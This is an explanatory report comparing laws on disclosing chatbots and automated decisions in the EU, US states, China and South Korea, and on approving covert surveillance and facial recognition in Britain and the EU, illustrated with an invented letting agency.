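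Many people who open a companion app already know that it is an AI, so these notices are meant to keep them from forgetting it as they grow attached. New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Washington also has the broadest rule against false claims, as Tobey and colleagues note, because providers must prevent a companion from expressly claiming to be human to any user, not only to minors.

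Reminders may not achieve much, since the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did little to change a chatbot's influence. New York has since gone beyond disclosure with a law, signed on 28 October 2026, that restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including simulated emotions and flattery (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The law comes closer to Klenk's view that a manipulative practice can still be wrong when everyone knows about it.

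### China and South Korea

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated content, have been in force since January 2023. A provider of a chat service that imitates a person must label it conspicuously if it could confuse or mislead the public. As in Europe, the duty falls on the provider, whether or not it intends to deceive. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed further rules for companion-like services, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

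South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI. The same duty covers "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care and lending, so it isn't limited to conversation. But the Act distinguishes users from people an AI affects, and only requires advance notice to users. If a software company sells a letting agency a program that ranks rental applicants, the "user" is more naturally the agency, and the applicants might not be told.

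The table compares the main rules. It leaves out the details of the nine companion laws that start in 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must disclose | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | An AI interacts directly with a person | Provider | Obvious cases; some criminal investigations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, bot law | Intent to mislead about identity and content, for a sale or a vote | Person using the bot | No liability if the bot is disclosed | None of its own |
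| Utah | A clear question from a consumer, or a high-risk regulated service | Supplier or professional | Safe harbour for AI that discloses throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation in the 2024 version |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer may be misled | Business using the chatbot | Cases that would mislead no reasonable consumer | Up to $1,000 |
| New York, companions | Use of a companion, with reminders every three hours | Operator | Business chatbots | Up to $15,000 a day |
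| California, companions | A reasonable user could take the companion for human | Operator | Business chatbots | Users can sue |
| China | A service that imitates people may mislead the public | Provider | Services unlikely to mislead | Set by other laws |
| South Korea | A product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI | Business offering it | Obvious cases; internal use | Up to 30 million won |

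The Utah figure comes from the Utah Legislature (2024), and the Maine figure comes from *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*, an article by the compliance company CompliancePoint. California's AI companion law gives users a private right of action, so they can bring their own cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). South Korea's government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

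The maximum fine in Europe is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. If the agency built Claire itself and turns over €2 million, it could owe at most €60,000. That may be more than it saves by not employing another negotiator.

### Enforcement so far

By late August 2026, no authority had announced a fine or a named investigation under Article 50 of the AI Act, and no case appears to have followed by early December. Four months is a short time for a new law, but a grace period doesn't explain the lack of cases, because the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI applied to both old and new chatbots from August. The grace period for existing systems, which ran until 2 December 2026, was for adding machine-readable marks to generated content.

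The authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). But some countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that only eight of the 27 member states had a listed national contact point for the Act.

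Any affected person may complain, but an applicant who thinks Claire Dawson is a real person has no reason to. If she finds out that Claire is an AI, she still has to work out where to complain. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most others, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains. The applicant is unlikely to know whose model wrote Claire's emails. The AI Office can forward a complaint sent to it by mistake if she agrees, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires her name and contact details.

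Insiders have better information, because the agency's staff and the company that supplied Claire know that it is software. The AI Office lets them report anonymously, but only about systems it supervises, so a clerk at a small agency may have to go to a national authority instead.

In the largest recent US cases, eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. No company is known to have faced action under the laws in the table for hiding that a chatbot is an AI.

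There is also little public evidence on how many companies comply. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama disclosed that they were AI before use, while ChatGPT showed only a standing reminder that it could make mistakes. People go to these products because they want an AI, so the companies lose almost nothing by disclosing it. A firm whose customers would prefer a human has more to lose by disclosing, and its emails are harder for outsiders to check.

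## What must people be told when an AI helps decide about them?

Most chatbot rules do not apply to programs that score or rank people without talking to them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, will require organisations to tell people about many such programs from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. Organisations must give notice before they use software in such a decision, and must send the person an account of the decision if it goes against them. A letting agency in Colorado would have to tell applicants about its ranking program, even if it had no chatbot.

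### A notice before, an account afterwards

The first notice must state clearly that the deployer has used or will use the software in a decision affecting the person, and explain how to find out more. The deployer can post a public notice instead of writing to each person, as long as the notice is prominent and easy to reach where people deal with the deployer, for example through a link beside an application form.

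Accepting a general notice at this stage spares the deployer work, since it can post the notice once, before it knows who will apply. The invented letting agency's web page would probably fail, because it is separate from the application form and says only that the agency "may" use automated tools. The agency could fix both faults by stating above the "submit" button that it uses automated tools, though many applicants would still scroll past the statement.

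The second duty is to the individual and applies after an "adverse outcome", which includes a refusal, the loss of a service, or terms so much worse than other people's that they are likely to limit the person's access. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must tell the person in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

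The person can then ask the deployer to correct factual errors in that data, but the deployer doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a review by a trained employee with the authority to override the decision, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An applicant could have someone else's eviction removed from her record, but if she thought her risk rating was too high, she would have to rely on the human review.

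The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) gives examples of what deployers would have to tell people. A private school that rejects a child partly because of inferences from social media would have to say so, and citing only "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. If the decision relied on a score, such as 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage, the deployer would have to disclose it. A deployer that couldn't explain how its software had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

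Under these rules, an applicant would first learn about the letting agency's social media screening when the agency turned her down. If the agency receives 10,000 applications a year for 250 flats, it would have to explain 9,750 rejections. It would almost certainly use software to write the explanations, and might be tempted to give everyone the same few reasons.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to part of a revised draft of 6 October. The draft would make deployers name each source of personal data, including the sources a data broker had used. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for firms with many suppliers and wants them to name only categories, such as "public records". But if a program confuses an applicant with an evicted tenant of the same name, she needs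 to know which database to correct, and the category "public records" wouldn't identify it.

Crenshaw also objects to giving people their scores on request, because someone could use the scores to learn how a model works and then cheat it. This is more plausible for a fraud model than for a tenant ranking, and one applicant's score reveals very little about either. The risk would grow if many people pooled their scores.

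Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after a decision, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied. These may include version numbers and change logs. The Act does not expressly require deployers to save every score and the data behind it. An inspector might therefore be able to work out which version of the ranking program was running in March, but not why it ranked a particular applicant sixth.

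### When does software influence a decision?

The duties apply only if software "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the choice. The agency's ranking program meets both conditions, because staff telephone only the top five. The duties don't apply to a tool that only summarises forms for an employee to read.

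It is harder to tell whether an AI materially influenced a decision when an employee sees its score and then decides for herself. Under the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, regulators would presume material influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the employee had independently reviewed substantial information.

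Crenshaw replies that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose an employee and a program each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The presumption would cover the 82% of decisions on which they agree, even if the employee always made up her mind before looking at the score. A more accurate program would agree with her more often, and its deployer would have more presumptions to rebut.

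The objection is right about causation, but someone has to bear the burden of proof. An applicant can't know what an employee thought before opening the score, but the employer can ask the employee to record her decision first. Without a presumption, a company could have someone glance at every score and claim that a person had decided. The October draft would make such a company produce evidence. It would also burden employers whose staff do think for themselves.

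### What Colorado leaves out

The Colorado General Assembly excluded advertising, marketing, search, differentiated product recommendations and content moderation from the law. It also excluded technologies for cybersecurity, spam filtering and fraud prevention, including identity checks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms. Health care providers are largely exempt, but they must tell patients in a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

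The exclusion for fraud exists because a detailed account could help a forger do better next time. But it also affects honest people whom the software gets wrong. If a program mistakes an applicant's genuine payslip for a forgery, the agency could argue that it owes her no account of that check. She has a good reason to want one, but the agency can't tell her from a forger when it decides whether to send one.

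Colorado's exclusions for content moderation and advertising are easier to defend because most individual decisions in these areas matter little. A platform that hides a joke does less harm than a bank that refuses a mortgage. But an advert can be the only way someone hears about a flat or a job, so deciding who sees it can matter as much as turning down an applicant.

### The duty of care that Colorado dropped

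The new law replaces one from 2024 that never took effect. The earlier law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means software unlawfully treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The legislature also removed requirements for deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, as well as duties to report to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

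*Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) points out that the 2024 law already included notices to consumers and rights to correct data and appeal. Colorado has since removed the law's duty of care and rewritten those notices and rights as the main protection.

Supporters thought this was a reasonable concession to get a law that companies could follow. The governor had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when signing the 2024 version. According to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, Kim Brown Wilmsen of the Colorado Technology Association called the replacement "more workable". The state's Chamber of Commerce supported it, and so did the ACLU of Colorado, a civil rights group. Senate President James Coleman, quoted by News From The States, argued that when technology affects people's lives, they "deserve to understand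 how decisions are being made".

Labour groups were less satisfied. The Sum & Substance reports that Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told legislators that the bill might be the best available but did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough". He wanted people to be able to sue, which the new law doesn't allow over a missing notice. The bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said that "everybody lost and everybody won". It passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

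The critics have the stronger case on discrimination, because it often shows up only when groups are compared. Suppose the agency's program rejects 30% of suitable applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another. Each rejected applicant gets an account with a plausible reason, such as a short rental history, but can't tell from it that the rates differ. The agency could find the difference by comparing the groups, which an impact assessment under the 2024 law might have required.

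Discrimination remains unlawful, and the new law states that developers and deployers may be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. But the duty to take precautions before anyone sues is gone. Supporters can fairly add that nobody knows how well that duty would have worked, since companies might have produced long assessments that changed nothing. The accounts may also help someone bring a discrimination case, because they identify the software and its developer.

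A lawsuit could delay enforcement. xAI, an AI company, challenged the 2024 law, and in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce it until 14 days after a ruling on the company's upcoming request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed the case as ongoing on 1 June. The new law removes many of the provisions xAI attacked, so EPIC thinks some or all of the company's claims may no longer matter.

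### Europe and decisions by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to inform people whether or not they refuse them something. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at that point how it will use the data. Under Article 14, a company that gets the data elsewhere must usually tell them within a month. Article 15 lets people ask for the information themselves.

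Article 22 covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a company makes such decisions, all three articles require it to disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. A company may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

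If the letting agency were in the EU, Article 14 would require it to tell an applicant that it had collected her social media posts, where it found them and why. In principle, it would also have to tell friends whose posts it analysed, unless doing so took disproportionate effort. The duty comes from collecting the data, so the agency couldn't avoid it by arguing that its software only assisted staff who made every final choice.

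The word "solely" appeared to leave a gap for scores that one company calculates and another uses. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

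The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company would have to explain much. The lender could say that an employee had decided, and it usually wouldn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but could say that it hadn't decided anything. The same reasoning could apply to a tenant-screening firm whose risk rating largely determines which tenants a landlord accepts. The ruling helps less when the score is one of several factors, and outsiders can't easily tell how strongly the staff relied on it.

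A second ruling, in February 2025, addressed what a useful explanation contains. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Handing over a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

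Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court required the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the information. Colorado's law also protects trade secrets, but it lets the deployer decide what to withhold and only requires it to tell the person that it has withheld something. The person can complain to the attorney general, but no independent body automatically reviews what was withheld.

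### The AI Act's later duties

The AI Act will go beyond the GDPR by covering software that only helps someone decide. Article 26(11) requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people that the system is being used on them, whether it makes decisions about them or helps make them. Like the GDPR's duties, this one applies whether or not the person is refused. Under Article 86, people who believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

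The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, but not private renting as such. The agency's ranking program would probably be covered only if it counted as assessing creditworthiness, which a score based heavily on income and debts might. A program that ranked the same applicants by how tidy and quiet they seemed wouldn't be covered, although losing a flat for that reason would hardly be easier to accept.

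These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators amended the Act that year and postponed the chapter containing Article 26(11) to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter and may formally apply already, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems in the postponed chapter. Someone seeking an explanation today would probably do better to invoke the GDPR.

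### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but Zweifel-Keegan finds that the two have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules apply only to businesses that exceed one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no minimum size and includes non-profits. A letting agency with $2 million in annual revenue and 10,000 applicants a year would have to comply in Colorado but probably not in California.

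California's rules cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This gives businesses a reason to provide proper human review, which may protect applicants better than a notice would. But a business that does so doesn't have to tell applicants that a program scored their forms. Colorado's law would require it to tell them if the score materially influenced the result.

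Where California's rules do apply, the notice is much fuller. The business must give it by the time it collects the data, and must describe the categories of information that affect the output, the type of output, and the human's role. It must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions. People can also ask for the output. Someone with good reason to distrust the software can therefore avoid it before it makes a mistake, while Colorado offers human review only after an adverse outcome.

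### Fifty years of refusal letters

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports from credit agencies and background-check companies. Anyone who uses such a report to refuse someone a loan, a job or a flat must tell that person which company supplied it, and that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Employers must also show the applicant the report before they refuse her. If the report confuses her with a convicted criminal, she can point this out while the job may still be open, a chance that Colorado's 30-day account doesn't guarantee.

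Neither of these laws requires the letter to mention software. A person can correct a false debt without knowing that a model used it, so these letters can help her more than a notice saying only that a model was used. The letters help less when the mistake is in the model itself. If a program wrongly treats every gap in employment as a sign of unreliability, the applicant's record may be accurate, and she would need to know how the program interpreted it.

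Colorado plans to let deployers add the newly required explanations to letters they already have to send. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer uses software and background reports to pick ten candidates from 87. The employer can add the information about the software and the right to human review to the letters it must already send the other 77. But the draft doesn't list the plain-language description of the software's role among the required additions, so some candidates might have to follow a link to learn much about the software.

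The table shows the main differences. It leaves out most exceptions.

| Rule | When it applies | Before the decision | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Software materially influences a decision in one of seven fields | General notice is enough | Account within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| California | Software replaces human judgment at a larger business | Detailed notice | Information on request |
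| GDPR, automated decisions | Software alone makes a significant decision, or a lender draws strongly on its score | Notice on collecting the data, or usually within a month if it came from elsewhere | Information on request |
| AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | A listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision | Deployer informs the person, at no fixed time | Explanation on request |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit | No notice about software | Reasons, or how to ask for them |
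| US background-check law | Someone uses a report against a person | Employers must get permission, and show the report before refusing | Source of the report and how to dispute it |

### People who never saw the offer

A notice triggered by a refusal reaches only people who have been refused. Suppose a property website's software chooses which of its 10,000 visitors see an advert for a flat, and shows it to 2,000. Forty of them apply, and the agency rejects 39. Under Colorado's law, the agency would owe each of those 39 an explanation. The other 8,000 visitors would hear nothing, because they never applied and the law doesn't count advertising as a consequential decision.

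Those 8,000 are also the least likely to complain. A rejected applicant at least knows that there was a flat, but if the website hid the advert from people with foreign names, they would see an ordinary page of other flats and have no reason to suspect anything. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's software had discriminated in this way when it selected who saw housing adverts. Meta settled the case, which began with an investigation by the federal housing department and did not depend on anyone receiving a notice.

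The same problem arises when recruiters use software to find candidates before advertising a job, and when lenders buy lists of people likely to repay. Someone the software passes over hasn't applied, so the recruiter or lender has no application to refuse. Telling everyone who missed an offer would be absurd, since each of us misses thousands of adverts a day. A regulator or researcher would have to compare the people who saw the offer with those who didn't, and would need the company's records to do it properly.

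New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, avoids part of this problem by attaching the notice to the price. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must generally display this notice beside it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Customers see the notice before they pay, whether the price is high or low, so they can try another shop or ask a friend to check the price.

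The sentence leaves out which data the business used and what other customers would pay. But it covers a common kind of hidden decision for which a refusal letter would be useless, because the customer gets what she asked for but pays more. It can't help someone the business never offered the product to.

### What happened to New York City's hiring notices?

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit for bias every year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using a tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it will assess. As in Colorado, a general notice can be enough, since employers may post it in the jobs section of their websites.

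In an early study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%). This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that largely decide the result or carry more weight than any other criterion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no notice might be breaking the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might not use such a tool at all.

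The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a more critical assessment in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in the two years to June 2025. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about them, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls.

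A candidate who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer is hiding its software or has none, so two complaints may not mean that candidates were content. Departments that wait for complaints will find employers that gave a poor notice more easily than those that gave none, and an employer that expects this has a reason not to give notice.

Colorado's proposed presumption would make it harder for employers to exempt themselves by claiming that a human had made the decision. But in October, EPIC and two other consumer advocacy groups warned the state's lawyers that deployers could still use parts of the draft rules to escape their responsibilities. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking action. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the law's first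 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

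## When does secret watching need permission first?

Police would ruin an operation if they told a suspected burglar that they were following him. British law lets them keep it secret but usually requires them to get permission first, and the secrecy is part of what makes permission necessary. Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, surveillance is covert only if someone carries it out in a manner "calculated to ensure" that its subjects don't know it is, or may be, happening.

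The test depends on how the watchers behave, so a suspect who spots the unmarked car behind him is still under covert surveillance. A shopper is not under covert surveillance just because she doesn't notice a large camera above her head. The words "may be" in the test also make it fairly easy for the police to watch openly, since a sign about cameras warns people that they might be watched, even if it doesn't tell them that an officer is watching them now.

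The government's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice* (2024) says that using the internet to watch someone may itself be a technique calculated to keep that person unaware, even if officials do nothing else to hide it. The surveillance may be overt if they have taken reasonable steps to tell people about it. A council investigator who read a suspect's posts without telling them could therefore be watching covertly without having decided to hide. The invented letting agency can screen applicants' posts without this kind of permission, because the approval system covers only listed public authorities, but it still has to obey data protection law.

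### Who has to approve

The Act divides covert surveillance into two main kinds. It is *directed* if officers carry it out for a specific investigation or operation and are likely to obtain private information about someone. It is *intrusive* if it concerns what happens in a home or private vehicle and involves a person or device there.

| What officials do | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Police follow a suspect around town (directed) | A superintendent |
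| Police hide a microphone in a suspect's flat (intrusive) | A chief constable, then an independent Judicial Commissioner |
| A council secretly watches a suspected benefit cheat (directed) | A council officer, then a magistrate |
| Plain-clothes police patrol a street known for shoplifting | Nobody, as this is general observation |
| Police hide to watch suspicious people they meet on patrol | Nobody, as this is an immediate response |

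A device outside a home counts as intrusive only if it consistently provides information as good as a device inside would. Doughty Street's *Hannah Smith acts in first Investigatory Powers Tribunal decision* describes a dispute over a camera with only a "very limited" view of a woman's garden, because a fence filled most of the picture. The tribunal said that whether surveillance is intrusive doesn't depend on the approving officer's intentions, and that the officer must know what the device can pick up. New AI software can make an old camera more revealing. If an update let a blurry street camera read the papers on someone's kitchen table, the police might need approval from a chief constable and a Judicial Commissioner, when a superintendent's approval had been enough before.

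Whoever approves the surveillance must believe that it is necessary for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime or protecting public health, and proportionate to its aim. Intrusive surveillance is allowed for fewer purposes, and where the purpose is to fight crime, the crime must generally be serious. Surveillance isn't proportionate if officers could reasonably get the information in a less intrusive way. In one of the code's examples, police suspect a man of repeatedly damaging a shop after a quarrel with its owner. Recording his daily movements would probably be disproportionate, because police could openly watch the shop instead.

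The approving officer must also consider the privacy of people who are merely near the suspect or in contact with him. If investigators use an automated system such as a search engine, they should explain its potential extent and limitations. For example, if a superintendent approves an AI tool to monitor one suspect's social media, and the tool also profiles each of his 300 contacts, she has approved much more surveillance than she may have realised.

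An ordinary written approval for directed surveillance lasts three months, and an urgent spoken one lasts 72 hours. Under the Act, surveillance is lawful if someone has properly authorised it and the officers keep to the terms of the approval. Officers who watch someone without approval don't automatically commit a crime, but their force may struggle to defend itself if the subject finds out and brings a human rights claim.

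### Quick reactions and watching everybody

Officers don't need approval for an immediate response to events if they couldn't reasonably have sought it in time. The code's examples include officers who hide while on patrol and police who monitor social media accounts during a public order incident.

The exception for immediate responses is hard to apply to software because software can respond immediately to everything. A program might notice a man trying car doors and follow him from camera to camera across a city. The first few minutes look like an immediate response. By the next morning, an officer would have had time to ask for approval, so the exception should no longer apply, even if the program never paused.

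Visible cameras usually don't need approval because people can see them or read the signs. But officers should consider getting approval if they plan to use them to watch a particular person secretly. In the code's example, police use a town's cameras to follow a suspected car thief who doesn't know anyone is interested in him. A police drone over a demonstration, though, normally counts as covert even with police markings, because people on the ground may not notice it.

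This approach is weaker when software watches everyone. Under the code, officials who use automated tools to look for common criminal terms online won't normally need approval, because their attention to any individual is likely to be "sufficiently cursory". That is true of a keyword search, but a language model could read 10,000 people's accounts overnight and write a page about each of them, which is more attention than most suspects used to get.

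Under the code, officials should consider seeking approval once a broad search begins to focus on specific people. With a language model, that could be when the model writes a profile of someone or when an officer opens it. The earlier point fits the code better, since the code treats systematically collecting and recording information about someone as a reason to seek approval. If only the later point counted, software could do most of the watching before anyone asked for permission.

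### American wiretaps

Under American federal wiretap law, which dates from 1968, the permission investigators need depends more on the kind of interception than on its secrecy. To listen to a suspect's phone calls, they normally need an order from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime listed in the law, and that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. They also need a court order to record only the numbers the suspect dials, but for that a prosecutor only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. The wiretap law requires no order to intercept a conversation if one participant consents, even if that participant is an undercover officer.

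The suspect is equally unaware in all three cases. The cases differ in how much the investigators learn and in whether the suspect chose to talk to the person who passed on his words. In 1971 the US Supreme Court accepted the use of an informant carrying a hidden radio transmitter, reasoning that anyone who confides in another person risks confiding in a police informant.

Police who tap a suspect's call and use AI to transcribe his confession need an order because of the tap, whatever software they use afterwards. If an AI persona draws the same confession out of a suspect in a private chat, they probably need no wiretap order, because the police are a party to the conversation. The suspect in the chat is arguably more deceived than the one on the phone, since he is wrong about whom he is talking to as well as who is listening. A rule based on awareness would give him at least as much protection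 as the suspect whose call was tapped.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. British police normally use it openly and put up signs, so the approval system in the 2000 Act doesn't apply. But according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), national police guidance says that a superintendent or more senior officer should authorise each deployment in writing, although an inspector may do so in an emergency.

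Open facial recognition needs approval from the same rank as directed surveillance, so being open about the cameras hasn't made permission easier to get. The main difference is that Parliament wrote the rules for covert surveillance into law, while the rules for open facial recognition come from police guidance and a mix of more general laws.

How open the police are with the people they target is also debatable. A wanted man who reads the sign learns that the police are checking faces, but not that his own is on the watchlist. He is in much the same position as the suspected car thief, who could see the town's cameras but didn't know that anyone was using them to follow him. The police can reply that a fugitive who sees the sign will easily guess that he is on the list, but this is less convincing for someone who doesn't know the police are looking for him.

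In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two claimants argued before the High Court of Justice that London's Metropolitan Police had left officers too much freedom to decide where to use facial recognition cameras and whom to look for. The court disagreed. The force's policy allows only three uses: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Officers must assess every time whether the use is proportionate, including whether the cameras might deter people from protesting. If a face doesn't match, the system immediately deletes the biometric data.

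The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the benefits justify scanning so many people. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that during a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force also reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. Without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused, but they can deter only people who know or suspect that they are there.

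Police had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The openness didn't prevent the mistake, but it helped him understand what had gone wrong and challenge the policy in court. If the police had used a hidden camera and followed him home instead, he might never have known about the mistake.

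### Searches after the event

After a crime, police can also compare an image of a face from security footage or a phone with photographs of people they have arrested. The Home Office counts more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national police database. The people in the photographs are unlikely to notice, even if police put up signs in the street.

The public seems more comfortable with these searches than with live cameras. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 81% thought that searching after the event was always or usually acceptable, compared with 59% for live facial recognition to fight crime. This counts against making awareness the main test, since more people accepted the method that is harder to notice. They may have done so because the police start from a particular crime and don't need to scan a crowd.

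Whether the police act overtly or covertly is only one of nine factors that the Home Office lists as affecting how far these technologies interfere with privacy. Others include the seriousness of the harm and the number of people affected. But the consultation left out covert uses, on the ground that the 2000 Act already regulates them strictly. *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from the research project PROBabLE Futures, instead proposes one framework for covert and overt uses, in which an independent regulator would have to approve the riskiest uses in advance.

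In November 2026 the government said it would bring in a specific law, a new watchdog and a statutory code. Its consultation response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), still uses the term "overt surveillance technologies". The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both technologies, welcomed the plans, but *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) points out that they don't yet explain how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways.

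The courts have offered little guidance on secret use. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* notes that both leading British cases concerned facial recognition that the police used openly. A superintendent could presumably approve, as directed surveillance, a hidden camera that looked for one suspect, and treat the thousands of other faces it scanned as collateral intrusion. The courts have not tested whether scanning so many faces could be proportionate.

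### Facial recognition under the AI Act

EU law requires permission for facial recognition whether or not people know about it. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

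Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. A large sign beside the camera doesn't remove any of these requirements.

These rules would restrict British police. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Checking on the other 79 would be hard to justify under any of the EU's three exceptions unless the police already suspected them of a listed crime.

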